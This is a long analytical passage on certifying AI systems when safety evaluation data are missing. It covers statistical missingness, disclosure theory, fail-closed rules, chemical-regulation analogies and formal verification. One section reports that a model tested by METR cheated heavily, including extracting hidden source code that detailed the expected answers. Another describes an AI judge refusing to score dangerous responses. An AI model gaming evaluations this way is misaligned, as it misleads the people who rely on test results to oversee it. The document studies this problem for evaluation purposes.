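Data are *missing at random* if the gaps depend only on things the tester has recorded. Suppose a support agent has 1,000 short chats, of which 1% contain a failure, and 1,000 long chats, of which 4% do. The overall failure rate is 2.5%. Reviewers check 900 short chats and 300 long ones, chosen at random within each group, and find 9 failures in the short chats and 12 in the long. The raw rate is 21 in 1,200, or 1.75%, which is too low because the reviewers checked a smaller share of the long chats. But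 the tester recorded the length of every chat, so it can estimate the two rates separately and average them, which gives 2.5%.

Data are *missing not at random* if the gaps depend on the missing results themselves, even after the tester accounts for everything on record. Suppose customers delete half of the 50 chats with failures and a tenth of the others. The firm sees 25 failures in the remaining 1,780 chats, or 1.4%. It can't use these chats to correct the figure, because it can't tell from them how many of the deleted ones contained failures. Collecting 20 times as many chats would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

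AI tests can easily produce data that are missing not at random. To build their training data, López-Ávila and colleagues instruct a model to refuse harmful prompts. With one attempt per prompt, the model fails to produce an acceptable refusal for 8,009 of 40,293 prompts (19.9%). A standard procedure would discard those prompts, which the researchers suspect may be the hardest. Retrying with stronger instructions leaves only 79 failures. A benchmark built by discarding prompts in this way would contain only prompts that the model had already refused.

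An AI judge can cause the same problem by refusing to score dangerous material. Emmerson and colleagues checked their judges on 95 responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to score 12 of them. Ten of those were among the 15 responses about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. If the topic alone triggered the refusals, the scores are missing at random, because the tester knows the topic. But if the judge refused the most harmful responses within that topic, the five it scored make the tested models look safer than they are. The testers can't tell which happened from the judge's scores alone. Here, human raters had scored the same responses, so the testers could fill in the missing scores.

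Naik and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity. Their data were not missing completely at random, since software frameworks for building agents had nearly twice the odds of a missing rating. Agents with fewer gaps also tended to score higher on the capabilities the judges did rate (rank correlation 0.53). Better-built agents may be better documented, in which case a gap suggests a worse agent, or the selection of files may have favoured some agents over others. Naik and colleagues say their data cannot separate these explanations.

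When data are missing for a whole dimension, a certifier has no partial results to correct, so the reason they are missing may be the best evidence available. Often the developer chose not to test that dimension or not to publish the results, and developers benefit from leaving out bad results.

### What silence reveals

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news. They assumed that the seller knows the quality of its product, can prove it at no cost and cannot lie about it. They also assumed that buyers know the seller has this information.

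Suppose 600 developers each have one AI system, and the limit on some kind of harm is 1%. A third of the systems have a harm rate of 0.2%, a third 0.8% and a third 3.2%. Each developer knows its own system's rate and can publish it or stay silent. Buyers assume that each unpublished rate equals the average of all the unpublished rates.

If no developers publish their rates, buyers assume each has the average rate, 1.4%. This makes the developers at 0.2% look worse than they are, so they publish. The average among the rest rises to 2.0%, so the developers at 0.8% publish too. Only the developers at 3.2% stay silent, and buyers can infer their rate from that silence.

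Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that this reasoning fails if some sellers have no information and can't prove that they have none. Suppose only half of the developers in each group have tested their systems. The 300 untested developers have nothing to publish, and their average rate is 1.4%. If the 100 tested developers at 3.2% also publish nothing, no one can tell them apart from the untested ones. The 400 silent developers have an average rate of 1.85%, so those at 3.2% look better by staying silent, while tested developers with lower rates still publish. Half of the silent developers' systems exceed the limit.

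How bad silence looks depends on how many developers have a result:

| Developers with a test result | Average harm rate among silent developers | Silent developers above the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.46% | 36% |
| 50% | 1.85% | 50% |
| 90% | 2.75% | 83% |
| 100% | 3.20% | 100% |

A missing result is strong evidence of a problem when it is for a standard test that almost every large laboratory runs. A missing result for self-replication is weaker evidence, because many developers may never have tested for it. The 135 blank fields in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* are hard to interpret because outsiders don't know how many of the developers ran tests.

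The example leaves out other reasons why real developers might publish no result. A detailed result on biological weapons could help an attacker, so a responsible developer might withhold even a good one. Developers can also choose whether to test, whereas in the example chance decides who has a result. If a developer suspects that its rate is 3.2% and would have to publish any result, it does better by not testing, because buyers would then assume a rate of 1.85% if half of the others were tested.

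Even so, a missing result in this example is always some evidence that the system exceeds the limit. A third of all the systems exceed it, and in every row of the table the share is higher among systems whose developers report no result. When very few developers have run the test, the share is only slightly higher.

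## Rules for dimensions with missing data

The retailer's testing firm has no results for manipulation but still has to report to the buyer. Developers, statisticians and regulators use at least seven rules for handling such gaps, and these rules lead to very different conclusions about the same support agent.

| Rule | Result for the support agent |
|---|---|
| Drop manipulation and average the rest | Mean observed failure rate of 0.55% |
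| Estimate manipulation from similar agents | Mean of 0.64%, if similar agents manipulate customers in 1% of chats |
| Report the range from best to worst case | Mean between 0.44% and 20.44% |
| Withhold the certificate | No certificate |
| Mark manipulation unresolved and restrict use | At most a limited pilot, with safeguards against the untested harm |
| Demand an extra safety margin | No result, because there is no manipulation rate to add a margin to |
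| Certify the measured dimensions and name the rest | A restricted certificate for privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and discriminatory treatment |

The restricted certificate also leaves out replies to users in crisis, because 500 conversations without harm were too few to show that the harm rate is below the 0.1% limit. The averages in the table can't support a conjunctive certificate, however low they are. But many published safety scores are averages, and the people who compute them also have to deal with missing data.

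### Dropping the dimension

The quickest rule is to leave the missing dimension out and divide by the weights that remain. Halder, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *SecLens*, do this when they score 12 AI models on finding security flaws in code. They define 35 dimensions and five roles, such as head of security and head of engineering. Each role uses 12 to 16 of the dimensions and divides 80 points of weight among them. If s_i is a model's score on dimension i, from 0 to 1, and w_i is the weight of that dimension, then

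role score = 100 × Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i

where both sums cover only the dimensions with data.

Dropping a missing dimension gives the same result as filling it in with the model's average on the others. Dropping manipulation therefore means assuming, without evidence, that the support agent manipulates customers in 0.55% of chats. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a preprint on predicting benchmark scores, fills each gap with the model's average as one of its simple baselines for judging better methods.

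One SecLens role measures whether a model can work by itself, and 18 of its 80 points are for using tools. In one of the two tests, the models read the code in their prompt and have no tools, so the score excludes those 18 points. All 12 models got an A for this role without using any tools. Eleven of them also took the test with tools, and all 11 scored lower, with five falling to a B. Harder tasks may explain some of the drop.

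This rule also rewards developers who skip expensive tests. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cheaper test cost $44.81 and gave a score of 85.7 for independent work, while the test with tools cost $639.09 and gave 75.4.

Dropping a dimension can also lower a good system's score. Qwen3-Coder-Plus had the highest score for the head of engineering, 76.9, with no data on cost. Under the paper's formula, leaving cost out is equivalent to assuming that the model costs about 12 cents per task. The eight models with cost data cost between half a cent and 11 cents per task, so including its real cost would probably have raised Qwen3-Coder-Plus's score. Halder and colleagues warn readers to consider these gaps when they compare providers.

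### Estimating the missing result

A better estimate uses results from other systems. Researchers put the known scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then estimate the missing scores from patterns in the known ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* uses a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Some of the methods it compares rely on similarities between models' scores, and others rely on benchmarks whose scores tend to rise and fall together.

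*CollabEval* (2026) applies the idea to single prompts. It uses the results of related models to predict how a new model would do on prompts nobody has run it on, then corrects the predictions for bias. A correction like this needs some real results from the new model to show how far off the predictions are. The retailer's firm has no real results on manipulation, so it couldn't make the correction.

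Predictions are also weakest where data are scarce. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tests a new method, MatrixFormer, on four tables of benchmark scores. On the two with many gaps, an established method did little better than guessing each benchmark's average. With 15 benchmarks selected, MatrixFormer's typical error was 15% smaller than the established method's on one table and 23% smaller on the other. But a certifier needs to know how high the missing harm rate could plausibly be, and can't learn that from a small average error.

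Systems with the least public evidence also tend to have the most estimated values. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) includes a safety table in which 13 of the 70 basic entries are estimates. Six of the seven entries on the evidence for Grok 4 rest on estimates, and the other rests on a mixture of reported and estimated values. All seven for Claude Opus 4.5 rest on reported results. According to the preprint, the table is an illustration and should not be read as a ranking.

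The retailer could estimate how often its support agent manipulates customers by looking at other support agents built on the same model. That estimate could be far too low if the retailer's prompt tells its agent to talk customers out of refunds and the other agents' prompts don't. Estimates are more useful as a warning than as evidence of safety. If every similar agent manipulated customers in 5% of chats, the retailer would have good reason to hold its own agent back until someone tested it.

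### The range from best to worst case

Instead of guessing, a tester can report every value that the missing data allow. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces this approach to a 1989 paper by the economist Charles Manski. Suppose a share m of the outcomes is missing and the failure rate among the rest is f. If none of the missing outcomes is a failure, the overall rate is (1 − m)f. If all of them are failures, it is m higher, so

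(1 − m)f ≤ overall failure rate ≤ (1 − m)f + m

The width of the range equals the share of missing outcomes. Suppose an AI judge scores 450 of 500 chats, finds 10 failures and returns nothing for the other 50. The failure rate among all 500 is then between 2% and 12%.

Weak assumptions may narrow the range, and strong ones may reduce it to a single value, as noted in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which applies these methods to predictions about superintelligent AI. For example, if the unscored chats fail at most three times as often as the scored ones, the upper end drops from 12% to about 2.7%. If they fail exactly as often, the range shrinks to a single value, 2.2%. A tester who reports the range with and without each assumption lets readers decide which assumptions to accept.

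Even a few missing scores can matter when the limit is low. The support agent leaked no data in 500 conversations, which met the 1% limit. If the judge had failed to score two of those conversations, the worst case would be two leaks. The upper bound on the leak rate would then be 1.25%, which is above the limit, so the privacy limit would be unresolved.

*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) notes that the method's bounds cover the whole scale when a dimension has no data, so the support agent's manipulation rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The observed rates on the other four dimensions add up to 2.2%, so the average across all five is 0.44% if the manipulation rate is 0% and 20.44% if it is 100%. An average of 20.44% seems bad but tolerable, even though it describes an agent that manipulates every customer.

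### Three time horizons for one model

A tester who wants to assume the worst case has to know which direction is worse. When METR (2026) measured the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had to choose how to count cheating. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

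| How METR counts cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extended up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

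A long time horizon can be a sign of danger, and counting the cheating runs as failures then makes the model seem safer. That choice is strict only when a high score is an achievement, because cheating then earns no credit. Suppose a certificate required a time horizon below 167 hours, about one working month. If cheating counts as failure, the whole interval lies below the limit and Sol meets the requirement. If the cheating runs are excluded, the result is unresolved. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is well above the limit.

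The choice also changes how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder gives at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so Sol is either somewhat behind that model or far ahead of it, depending on the choice.

Counting cheats as successes probably overstates what Sol can do, since a model that finds the answer key hasn't solved the task. But accessing hidden files is a useful skill for an attacker. A certifier concerned with cyber misuse should therefore leave the dimension unresolved and publish all three figures.

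METR considers none of the three robust. It concluded that Sol's software and research skills were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR labels this conclusion an estimate. For cyber misuse and for biological and chemical risk, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the model as "High" capability and describes added safeguards.

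### Withholding the certificate

Under a fail-closed rule, a system can't be certified until the missing evaluation data is supplied. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) builds such a rule into the ProofAgent Index, which scores how ready an agent is for release. Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai, so this is a vendor's proposal.

The index has four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 100. They are the agent's behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and other context, its compliance with rules, and the organisation's control over it. The raw score is a geometric mean, and the final score is

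final score = min(raw score, cap)

The cap is normally 100. If the agent has a critical defect, or a required dimension lacks evidence, the cap falls to just below the release threshold. In the experiments, the threshold is 65 and the cap for defects is 64, so an agent with excellent scores on three dimensions and no evidence on the fourth can't be released.

The experiments did not test the rule for missing evidence, because all 12 configurations had scores on all four dimensions. The cap for critical defects made no difference, since the six blocked configurations scored below 57 without it. Bousetouane reports that the index ranks 98% of the pairs of passing and failing configurations correctly, compared with 80% for the behaviour score alone. The published scores contradict the 80% figure. Every passing configuration scored at least 96 on behaviour and every failing one at most about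 52, so the behaviour score alone would rank every pair correctly.

Complete evidence does not guarantee safety. Two configurations with all four scores and no critical defect were rated "ready with caveats", but both failed the separate test that Bousetouane used to check the index.

A certifier that withholds a certificate for missing data should also not record a failed test. The missing evidence may exist in files that the assessors didn't read, as it may for the agents that Naik and colleagues assessed. The developer still has to wait for the certificate, but buyers and rivals shouldn't treat an untested agent as one that has harmed people.

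### "No data, no market"

The European Union has applied a fail-closed rule to chemicals for almost two decades. Article 5 of its REACH regulation is titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and submit safety data, and larger quantities require more data.

Many companies brought substances to market with incomplete dossiers. The BfR, Germany's federal institute for risk assessment, checked dossiers against the requirements for several kinds of harm and environmental behaviour, such as damage to genes and build-up in living things. On average, 32% of dossiers failed each requirement for substances above 1,000 tonnes a year, and 19% failed for those between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. In both groups, the BfR could reach no conclusion on about 37%. At the start of the project, Springer (2015) found that 118 of 1,932 dossiers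 had no toxicity data.

A later report by Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2020), covers the 100 to 1,000 tonne group. It found that, on average, 45% of the data for a requirement was compliant, 24% was non-compliant and 31% was too complex to decide within the project.

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which runs REACH, finds gaps even more often. Kennedys' *ECHA guidance on rectifying information gaps in dossiers* reports that 93% of the dossiers it fully checked in 2021 needed more data. But at least some of ECHA's checks target dossiers that are likely to have gaps, as ChemLinked (2026) reports for 2025, so the German figures are probably a better guide to dossiers in general.

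Much of the trouble came from the alternatives to testing that REACH allows. A company can use results from a similar substance (*read-across*) or argue that it doesn't need to run a test. The BfR found that the justifications were often inadequate. In 2015, ECHA found gaps in 88 of 107 dossiers, and Food Packaging Forum (2016) reports that most were due to poorly justified waivers. This is like AI developers filling the gaps in a certificate with estimates and claims that a dimension doesn't apply.

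EVISA (2018) reported that the chemicals would stay in use despite the gaps, and that the authorities planned no extra enforcement in the short term. In practice, the rule was closer to requiring a dossier than to requiring complete data. Checking dossiers after registration is also slow. By the end of 2025, according to ChemLinked, ECHA had checked just over 30% of the substances that companies had registered before 2019 at 100 tonnes or more a year. An AI certifier with a fail-closed rule therefore has to examine the evidence, including any claim that a dimension doesn't apply, before it issues the certificate.

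### Marking the gap and restricting use

A retailer may need some answer between full release and none. *R-BED* separates the four possible statuses of a claim from the decision about the system. The operator can deploy the system, restrict it, escalate the decision, fix the system or stop it. Srivastava sets eight rules for the first two decisions:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | A named person authorises use from a stated date until a stated expiry |
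| Invalidation | The record lists what would end the authorisation and how the operator would notice |
| Refuted claims | No deployment with a refuted claim, or while an absolute prohibition is unresolved; thresholds come before tests |
| Unresolved claims | No deployment while a claim about a high-consequence harm is unresolved |
| Restrictions | A restriction limits scope, exposure, duration and population; for a high-consequence harm whose claim is refuted or unresolved, a proven control outside the model must also keep the harm from reaching people |
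| Safeguards | A safeguard counts only if evidence shows that it works |
| Independence | For high-consequence harms, the team that builds or runs the system can't supply all the evidence, and someone else approves the decision |
| Remaining risk | The record gives an upper bound or admits that the risk is unknown, and never leaves it at zero by default |

A harm is high-consequence if it is severe or irreversible, even when a safeguard exists. An operator may make an exception to a rule, with a reason, an approver and an expiry date, but the exception doesn't change the status of the evidence or resolve an unresolved claim.

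In Srivastava's invented example, the refund agent gets a pilot on 5% of support tickets for 30 days. The 5% limit would not be enough by itself, because it reduces the number of customers at risk without protecting any of them. The pilot depends on the server-side refund check and on a second check that stops the agent from opening any account except the logged-in customer's. The second check also let nothing through in 60 forced attempts. The retailer also has insurance against payment fraud, which the record must list as a transfer of risk because insurance doesn't prevent harm.

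For the support agent, both crisis replies and manipulation are unresolved. A dangerous reply to a suicidal customer could do irreversible harm, so a small pilot would need a control outside the model, such as a filter that sends distressed customers to human staff. At 97.5% confidence, the agent gives dangerous replies in at most 0.74% of crisis conversations. If tests showed at the same confidence that the filter misses at most 13% of distressed customers, the combined rate would be just under the 0.1% limit. This assumes that the agent does no worse with the customers the filter misses than with the others, which could be wrong because the least obvious cases may be hard for both the filter and the agent.

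Manipulation needs a different safeguard. The server could send a claim form to every customer who mentions a refund, whatever the agent has told them. This would help customers change their minds, although the agent could still pressure them.

Srivastava acknowledges that the rules only check a record, and that a record based on poor tests can satisfy all eight even if the system is unsafe. The rules' requirements also depend on which harms the operator classes as high-consequence. A retailer that regards manipulation as minor and doesn't prohibit it outright could fully deploy the agent without ever testing for it.

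### Adding a safety margin

Pesticide regulators have long had to set limits with incomplete data. They traditionally divide the highest dose that did no harm in animal studies by 100, allowing a factor of ten for differences between animals and people and another ten for differences among people. The US Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 adds a further factor of ten to protect infants and children, partly because data on them may be incomplete. If the harmless dose was 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the extra factor lowers the permitted dose from 0.1 milligrams to 0.01. The Environmental Protection Agency may use a different factor only if reliable data show that infants and children would still be safe.

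The extra factor gives companies a reason to collect the missing data, since better data can raise the limit again. But under the drop-and-reweight rule, a company may do better by not collecting it.

An AI certifier could use the same approach when a test covers most of a dimension. Suppose one chat in ten has an attachment, and the firm has tested for privacy leaks only in chats without one. The certifier could tighten the limit for the tested chats from 1% to 0.1%, which raises the minimum number of clean trials from 299 to 2,995. If the agent just meets the tighter limit, its overall leak rate stays within 1% as long as chats with attachments leak at most 9.1% of the time, or 91 times as often as the others. Even that margin could be too small, because a flaw in how the agent opens files could cause a leak in every chat with an attachment.

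The tenfold margin doesn't work for manipulation, because the rate it would multiply is unknown. The pesticide rule works because the regulator has other studies of the same chemical, which provide a dose to divide by ten. Toxicologists can also look back at cases where a missing study arrived later and check whether the margin was large enough. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems, so a tenfold margin would be borrowed from another field without evidence that it is large enough.

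### Certifying what was measured

The firm could instead certify the dimensions that passed and list the others. The support agent's certificate would cover privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and discriminatory treatment, and would mark crisis replies as unresolved and manipulation as untested. This is honest as long as nobody calls the result a certificate of no significant harm.

Openly stating that data is missing makes a large difference. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) illustrates this in another setting, testing AI agents that lack permission to see some of the documents relevant to a question. In its due-diligence scenario, a baseline that silently skips the hidden documents presents an incomplete answer as complete every time, while a baseline that adds a warning never does, although both score 0.583 for the answer itself.

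The wording of the certificate can still mislead. "The agent met the limit on all three certified dimensions" and "the agent met the limit on three of five dimensions" describe the same evidence. Zhu and Chang recommend reporting both kinds of figure for automated evaluators: how well the evaluator did when it had enough evidence, and how often it gave a correct and usable result across all the cases it was supposed to handle. They also want the gaps broken down by the conditions that matter in use. For the retailer, listing missing results by language or type of customer might reveal that most concern the same people.

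A restricted certificate also needs a stricter statistical test if the firm chooses the dimensions after seeing the results. The firm tested four dimensions and would certify the three that passed, so it should divide its 5% error allowance by four. The upper bound for privacy then rises to 0.87%, still within the limit of 1%. But the bound for unauthorised actions rises to 1.27% against a limit of 1%, and the bound for discrimination rises to 5.5% against a limit of 5%, so the firm could certify only privacy. If the firm had fixed the three dimensions in advance and required the agent to pass all of them, it would not need the correction.

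### Who pays for a missing result

The main objection to fail-closed rules is that they favour rich developers. Testing ten dimensions against a limit of 0.1% takes at least 29,950 clean conversations. If people review each one at a cost of $5, the total is about $150,000. That is 0.15 cents per conversation for a platform with 100 million conversations a year, but $150 per conversation for a shop with 1,000. The shop might give up on certification even if its agent is safer than the platform's.

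Fail-closed rules may also skew certification toward harms that are easy to measure. If one missing result blocks the certificate, whoever writes the list of dimensions has a reason to leave out those with no good test. The preprint *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) raises a similar concern about draft guidelines from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. It argues that if evaluators access models only through a programming interface and focus narrowly on accuracy, they will not measure other things that matter for safety, such as how consistently the public product answers and whether its safeguards hold.

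Both objections are serious, but dropping the dimension or estimating the missing result would only shift the burden to the people the system might harm. Cheaper shared tests would help small developers more than weaker rules would. A certifier can also make the rule less rigid.

One rule is to require more evidence for more severe harms. *R-BED* blocks deployment while any claim about a high-consequence harm is unresolved. An unresolved claim about a lesser harm blocks deployment only if the claim is an absolute prohibition. REACH sets its tiers by quantity instead, so a substance sold in small amounts needs less data. For AI, severity seems the better basis, because a suicidal customer needs a safe answer whether the system serves a small shop or a large platform. Better evidence about occasional lost refunds can wait. The certifier would have to assign harms to tiers before testing, including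 those that nobody can yet measure.

Provisional approval is another option, and for some harms it may be the only one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some problems with AI agents, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use. If so, an agent could never meet a rule that required complete evidence before any use. The danger is that the provisional period continues indefinitely. The UK has run its own version of REACH since 2021, with transitional rules that give companies more time to submit data. Most of the dossiers that HSE, the British safety regulator, had received by the end of 2025 still contained little data, according to its *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*.

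Deadlines seem to work better when someone enforces them. ECHA reported at the BfR that 1,235 of 1,442 concluded evaluations (86%) ended with compliant information. This excludes evaluations that were still open, so it probably overstates how often companies comply, but many dossiers did improve once the agency demanded specific data.

For the retailer, the certifier could combine these measures in a 30-day pilot. If the shop has 20,000 chats a month and the agent handles 5% of them, the pilot produces about 1,000 chats. Suppose the firm sets a 1% limit for manipulation beforehand. Reviewers would then have to read a random sample of at least 299 chats and find no manipulation. If reviewers haven't done this by day 30, the authorisation automatically expires and the agent goes offline.

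## Whether the full claim can be verified

Suppose the retailer's pilot goes well. Reviewers find no manipulation, the firm runs enough crisis conversations to test the 0.1% limit, and the support agent's upper bounds are now within the limits on all five dimensions. The retailer wants to tell customers that an outside firm has *verified* that its agent does no significant harm. "Verified" could mean at least three things.

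The weakest standard is that nobody has refuted the claim yet. The agent met that standard for manipulation before anyone had tested it for manipulation, so meeting the standard is evidence for the claim only if people have tried hard to find a failure and reported every attempt.

In a stronger sense, verifying the claim means supporting it with tests at a stated confidence. The firm can verify the five limits this way, although no affordable benchmark can do so for very rare harms, and a safe agent becomes less likely to pass as the list of harms grows. But "no significant harm", read literally, also covers harms that aren't on the list, and the firm has no trials for those.

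The strongest form of verification is proof. In *formal verification*, someone writes a requirement in a mathematical language, and a computer checks a proof that the software meets it. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a thesis on using AI to write such proofs, this guarantees that the program meets its full specification, which testing does not. The retailer could probably get a proof that its server never pays a refund above the cap, but to prove that the agent never manipulates customers, it would first need a mathematical definition of manipulation.

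### When evidence settles a decision

The preprint *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) gives an exact condition for when test results are enough to decide something, such as whether to certify a system. They are enough if and only if every system that would produce those results calls for the same decision. Test results therefore can't settle whether to certify a system if they could come from both a system that deserves the certificate and one that doesn't.

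Two hypothetical support agents, Birch and Cedar, have identical results for privacy, unauthorised actions, crisis replies and discrimination, but nobody has tested either for manipulation. Birch manipulates 0.2% of its customers and Cedar 20%, so with a limit of 1%, only Birch could qualify for a certificate. A certifier who has only the shared results must make the same decision about both agents, and so will be wrong about one of them.

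In symbols, let E(s) be the evidence about system s and D(s) the correct decision. The evidence is sufficient if some rule φ gives

D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every system s

Any score calculated from the evidence has the form h(E(s)). Birch and Cedar have the same E, so they get the same score whatever h is. New weights, a different average or a more sophisticated estimate of uncertainty can't give them different scores without new results.

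Telling them apart requires new information, such as a manipulation test, or a justified assumption that links manipulation to something the firm has measured. In one of Mansouri and Arai's simulations, the evidence alone was enough to settle 16.1% of cases. Adding a correct equation that linked the hidden quantity to the measured one raised this to 97.0%, with no false certificates. They knew the equation was correct because they had built it into the simulation, but a certifier who assumed a false equation could certify Cedar.

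The strict condition is too demanding even for dimensions with plenty of data, because a clean result never completely rules out harm above the limit. Mansouri and Arai therefore also give versions that tolerate a small loss from wrong decisions. More privacy conversations can make the remaining doubt about privacy as small as the certifier likes, but they provide no evidence about Cedar's manipulation.

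### Results from chemistry and materials science

Mansouri and Arai applied their condition to public data on chemicals (Tox21) and materials (JARVIS), where the correct answers are known. For Tox21, they used seven laboratory tests of each compound to predict the result of another test, which checks for a cellular stress response. For JARVIS, they used predictions of a material's formation energy to decide whether its band gap, which affects how it conducts electricity, was above a threshold.

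They compared two policies on cases held back from the data. The first gave every case the most common answer among known cases with the same or similar evidence. The second decided a case only if all of those known cases agreed (and, for Tox21, only if there were at least 50 of them), and sent the rest for direct measurement.

| | Tox21 | JARVIS |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions when the majority decides every case | 1.19% | 20.3% |
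| Cases the cautious policy decided at once | 0.66% | 2.46% |
| Wrong decisions after measuring the rest | 0.027% | 0.128% |

The cautious policy makes far fewer errors because it measures the missing quantity directly in more than 97% of cases. All of its remaining errors were in the few cases it decided without measuring. About 4% of those decisions were wrong for Tox21 and about 5% for JARVIS, so these cases were not especially safe. The results support testing a missing dimension, but they give little support for ever skipping the test.

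The Tox21 data also show that an error rate can be low even when the evidence is weak. By the preprint's formula, 97.9% of the compounds shared their seven results with at least one compound that had the opposite answer. The majority policy had a low error rate mainly because one answer is much more common than the other. The best guess from the seven tests makes 85% as many errors as giving every compound the more common answer.

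The logical condition still applies to AI systems, but none of these percentages carries over. The nearest evidence comes from eight simple programs that read handwritten digits. In a median of 22.7% of cases, their results on clean images didn't settle whether they would also read blurred, noisy or partly covered versions correctly. Nobody has a collection of AI agents with known harm rates comparable to chemists' thousands of compounds with known answers, so a certifier can't calculate how often agents with identical test results cause different levels of harm.

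### Choosing the next measurement

When the evidence is insufficient, Mansouri and Arai choose the next measurement by how many decisions it would settle. They start with cases whose answers they know, add one candidate measurement to the existing evidence, and regroup the cases. Then they count the cases that are in groups where every case has the same answer. They do this for every candidate, keep the one that settles the most cases, or the most per unit of cost, and repeat the process.

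For quantities that behave linearly, they also have a formula for the value of a candidate measurement q:

value(q) = ⟨r, q⊥⟩² / (‖q⊥‖² × c_q)

r is the part of the deciding quantity that existing tests can't detect, q⊥ is the part of the new measurement that those tests don't cover, and c_q is the cost of the new measurement. The term in angle brackets measures how much r and q⊥ overlap. A new measurement is useless if it only repeats existing tests, because q⊥ is then zero, or if it doesn't overlap with r.

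On JARVIS, one measurement chosen by this approach settled 72.0% of the held-back cases, with wrong decisions on 0.54% of all cases. Choosing the measurement most like the benchmark, or the most uncertain one, settled 15.1%, with 3.69% wrong. The choice was easy, though, because one of the only two candidates was another calculation of the band gap that had a correlation of 0.98 with the answer, and the other was formation energy with noise added. On Tox21, where the candidates were four real laboratory tests, the best one settled only 5.64% of cases, and adding a second raised that to 6.58%.

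Mansouri and Arai calculate that sending the undecided cases for measurement is worthwhile on JARVIS if one measurement costs less than 20.7% of the cost of a wrong decision. On Tox21, where wrong decisions were already rare, the limit is 1.18%.

Before its pilot, the retailer still needed to test the agent for manipulation and crisis replies. More privacy tests would not have helped, because the agent had already met the privacy limit. Testing manipulation first made sense because its looser limit required only a tenth as many clean chats as the crisis test, and a clear failure would have made the crisis test unnecessary.

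### Harms outside the list

Suppose Birch and Cedar now have identical results on all five dimensions, but Cedar also encourages lonely customers to keep chatting until they depend on it. The results can't distinguish the two agents because dependence isn't one of the five dimensions. This time the firm doesn't know what to measure next, because Mansouri and Arai's procedure only chooses among measurements that someone has already proposed.

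Proofs have the same weakness. In a discussion of Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), one commenter distinguishes proving that a program does what its owner wants from proving that it can't damage anything else. The commenter imagines a program that sends a series of innocent-looking requests to someone else's database and triggers an unknown bug. To rule out such cases, someone would first have to specify every way a program's actions could harm the rest of the world.

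A certifier can narrow the gap by adding an open category for harm of any kind. If reviewers read 500 randomly chosen chats and find no harm, the upper bound on the share of chats with harm that a careful reader would recognise in a single chat is 0.6%. Reviewers might miss a user's dependence on the system, because it develops over many chats that each look friendly.

Harm can also occur when every component meets its requirements. Suppose a customer receives three broken lamps, and the agent correctly advises a separate refund request for each. The shop's fraud filter is required to close any account with three refund requests in a day, so the customer loses the account and the store credit in it.

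Some safety engineers define hazards with such cases in mind. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case outside conditions, even if no component has failed. The analyst turns each hazard into a constraint, here that no customer loses an account by following the agent's advice. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adds a second layer of constraints for what the system must do if it enters the hazardous state anyway, such as alerting staff to restore the account. The method could well have caught the lamp problem, but someone still has to think of each hazard, so even the longer list it produces may be incomplete.

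An AI system may also face different conditions in use than in testing, and may behave differently. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* summarises the International AI Safety Report 2026 as finding that current evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance.

### The proposal to replace testing with proof

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testing can never provide enough assurance for the most dangerous AI systems. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

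Their design has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification, or that the probability of violating it is below some bound.

The proof holds only as far as the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

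(1 − ε)^n

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is only 37%. Raising it to 95% requires an error rate of about 0.005% per step. By the rule of three, checking that rate by observation would take about 60,000 steps without an error, so a proof about the real world can still depend on a very large test.

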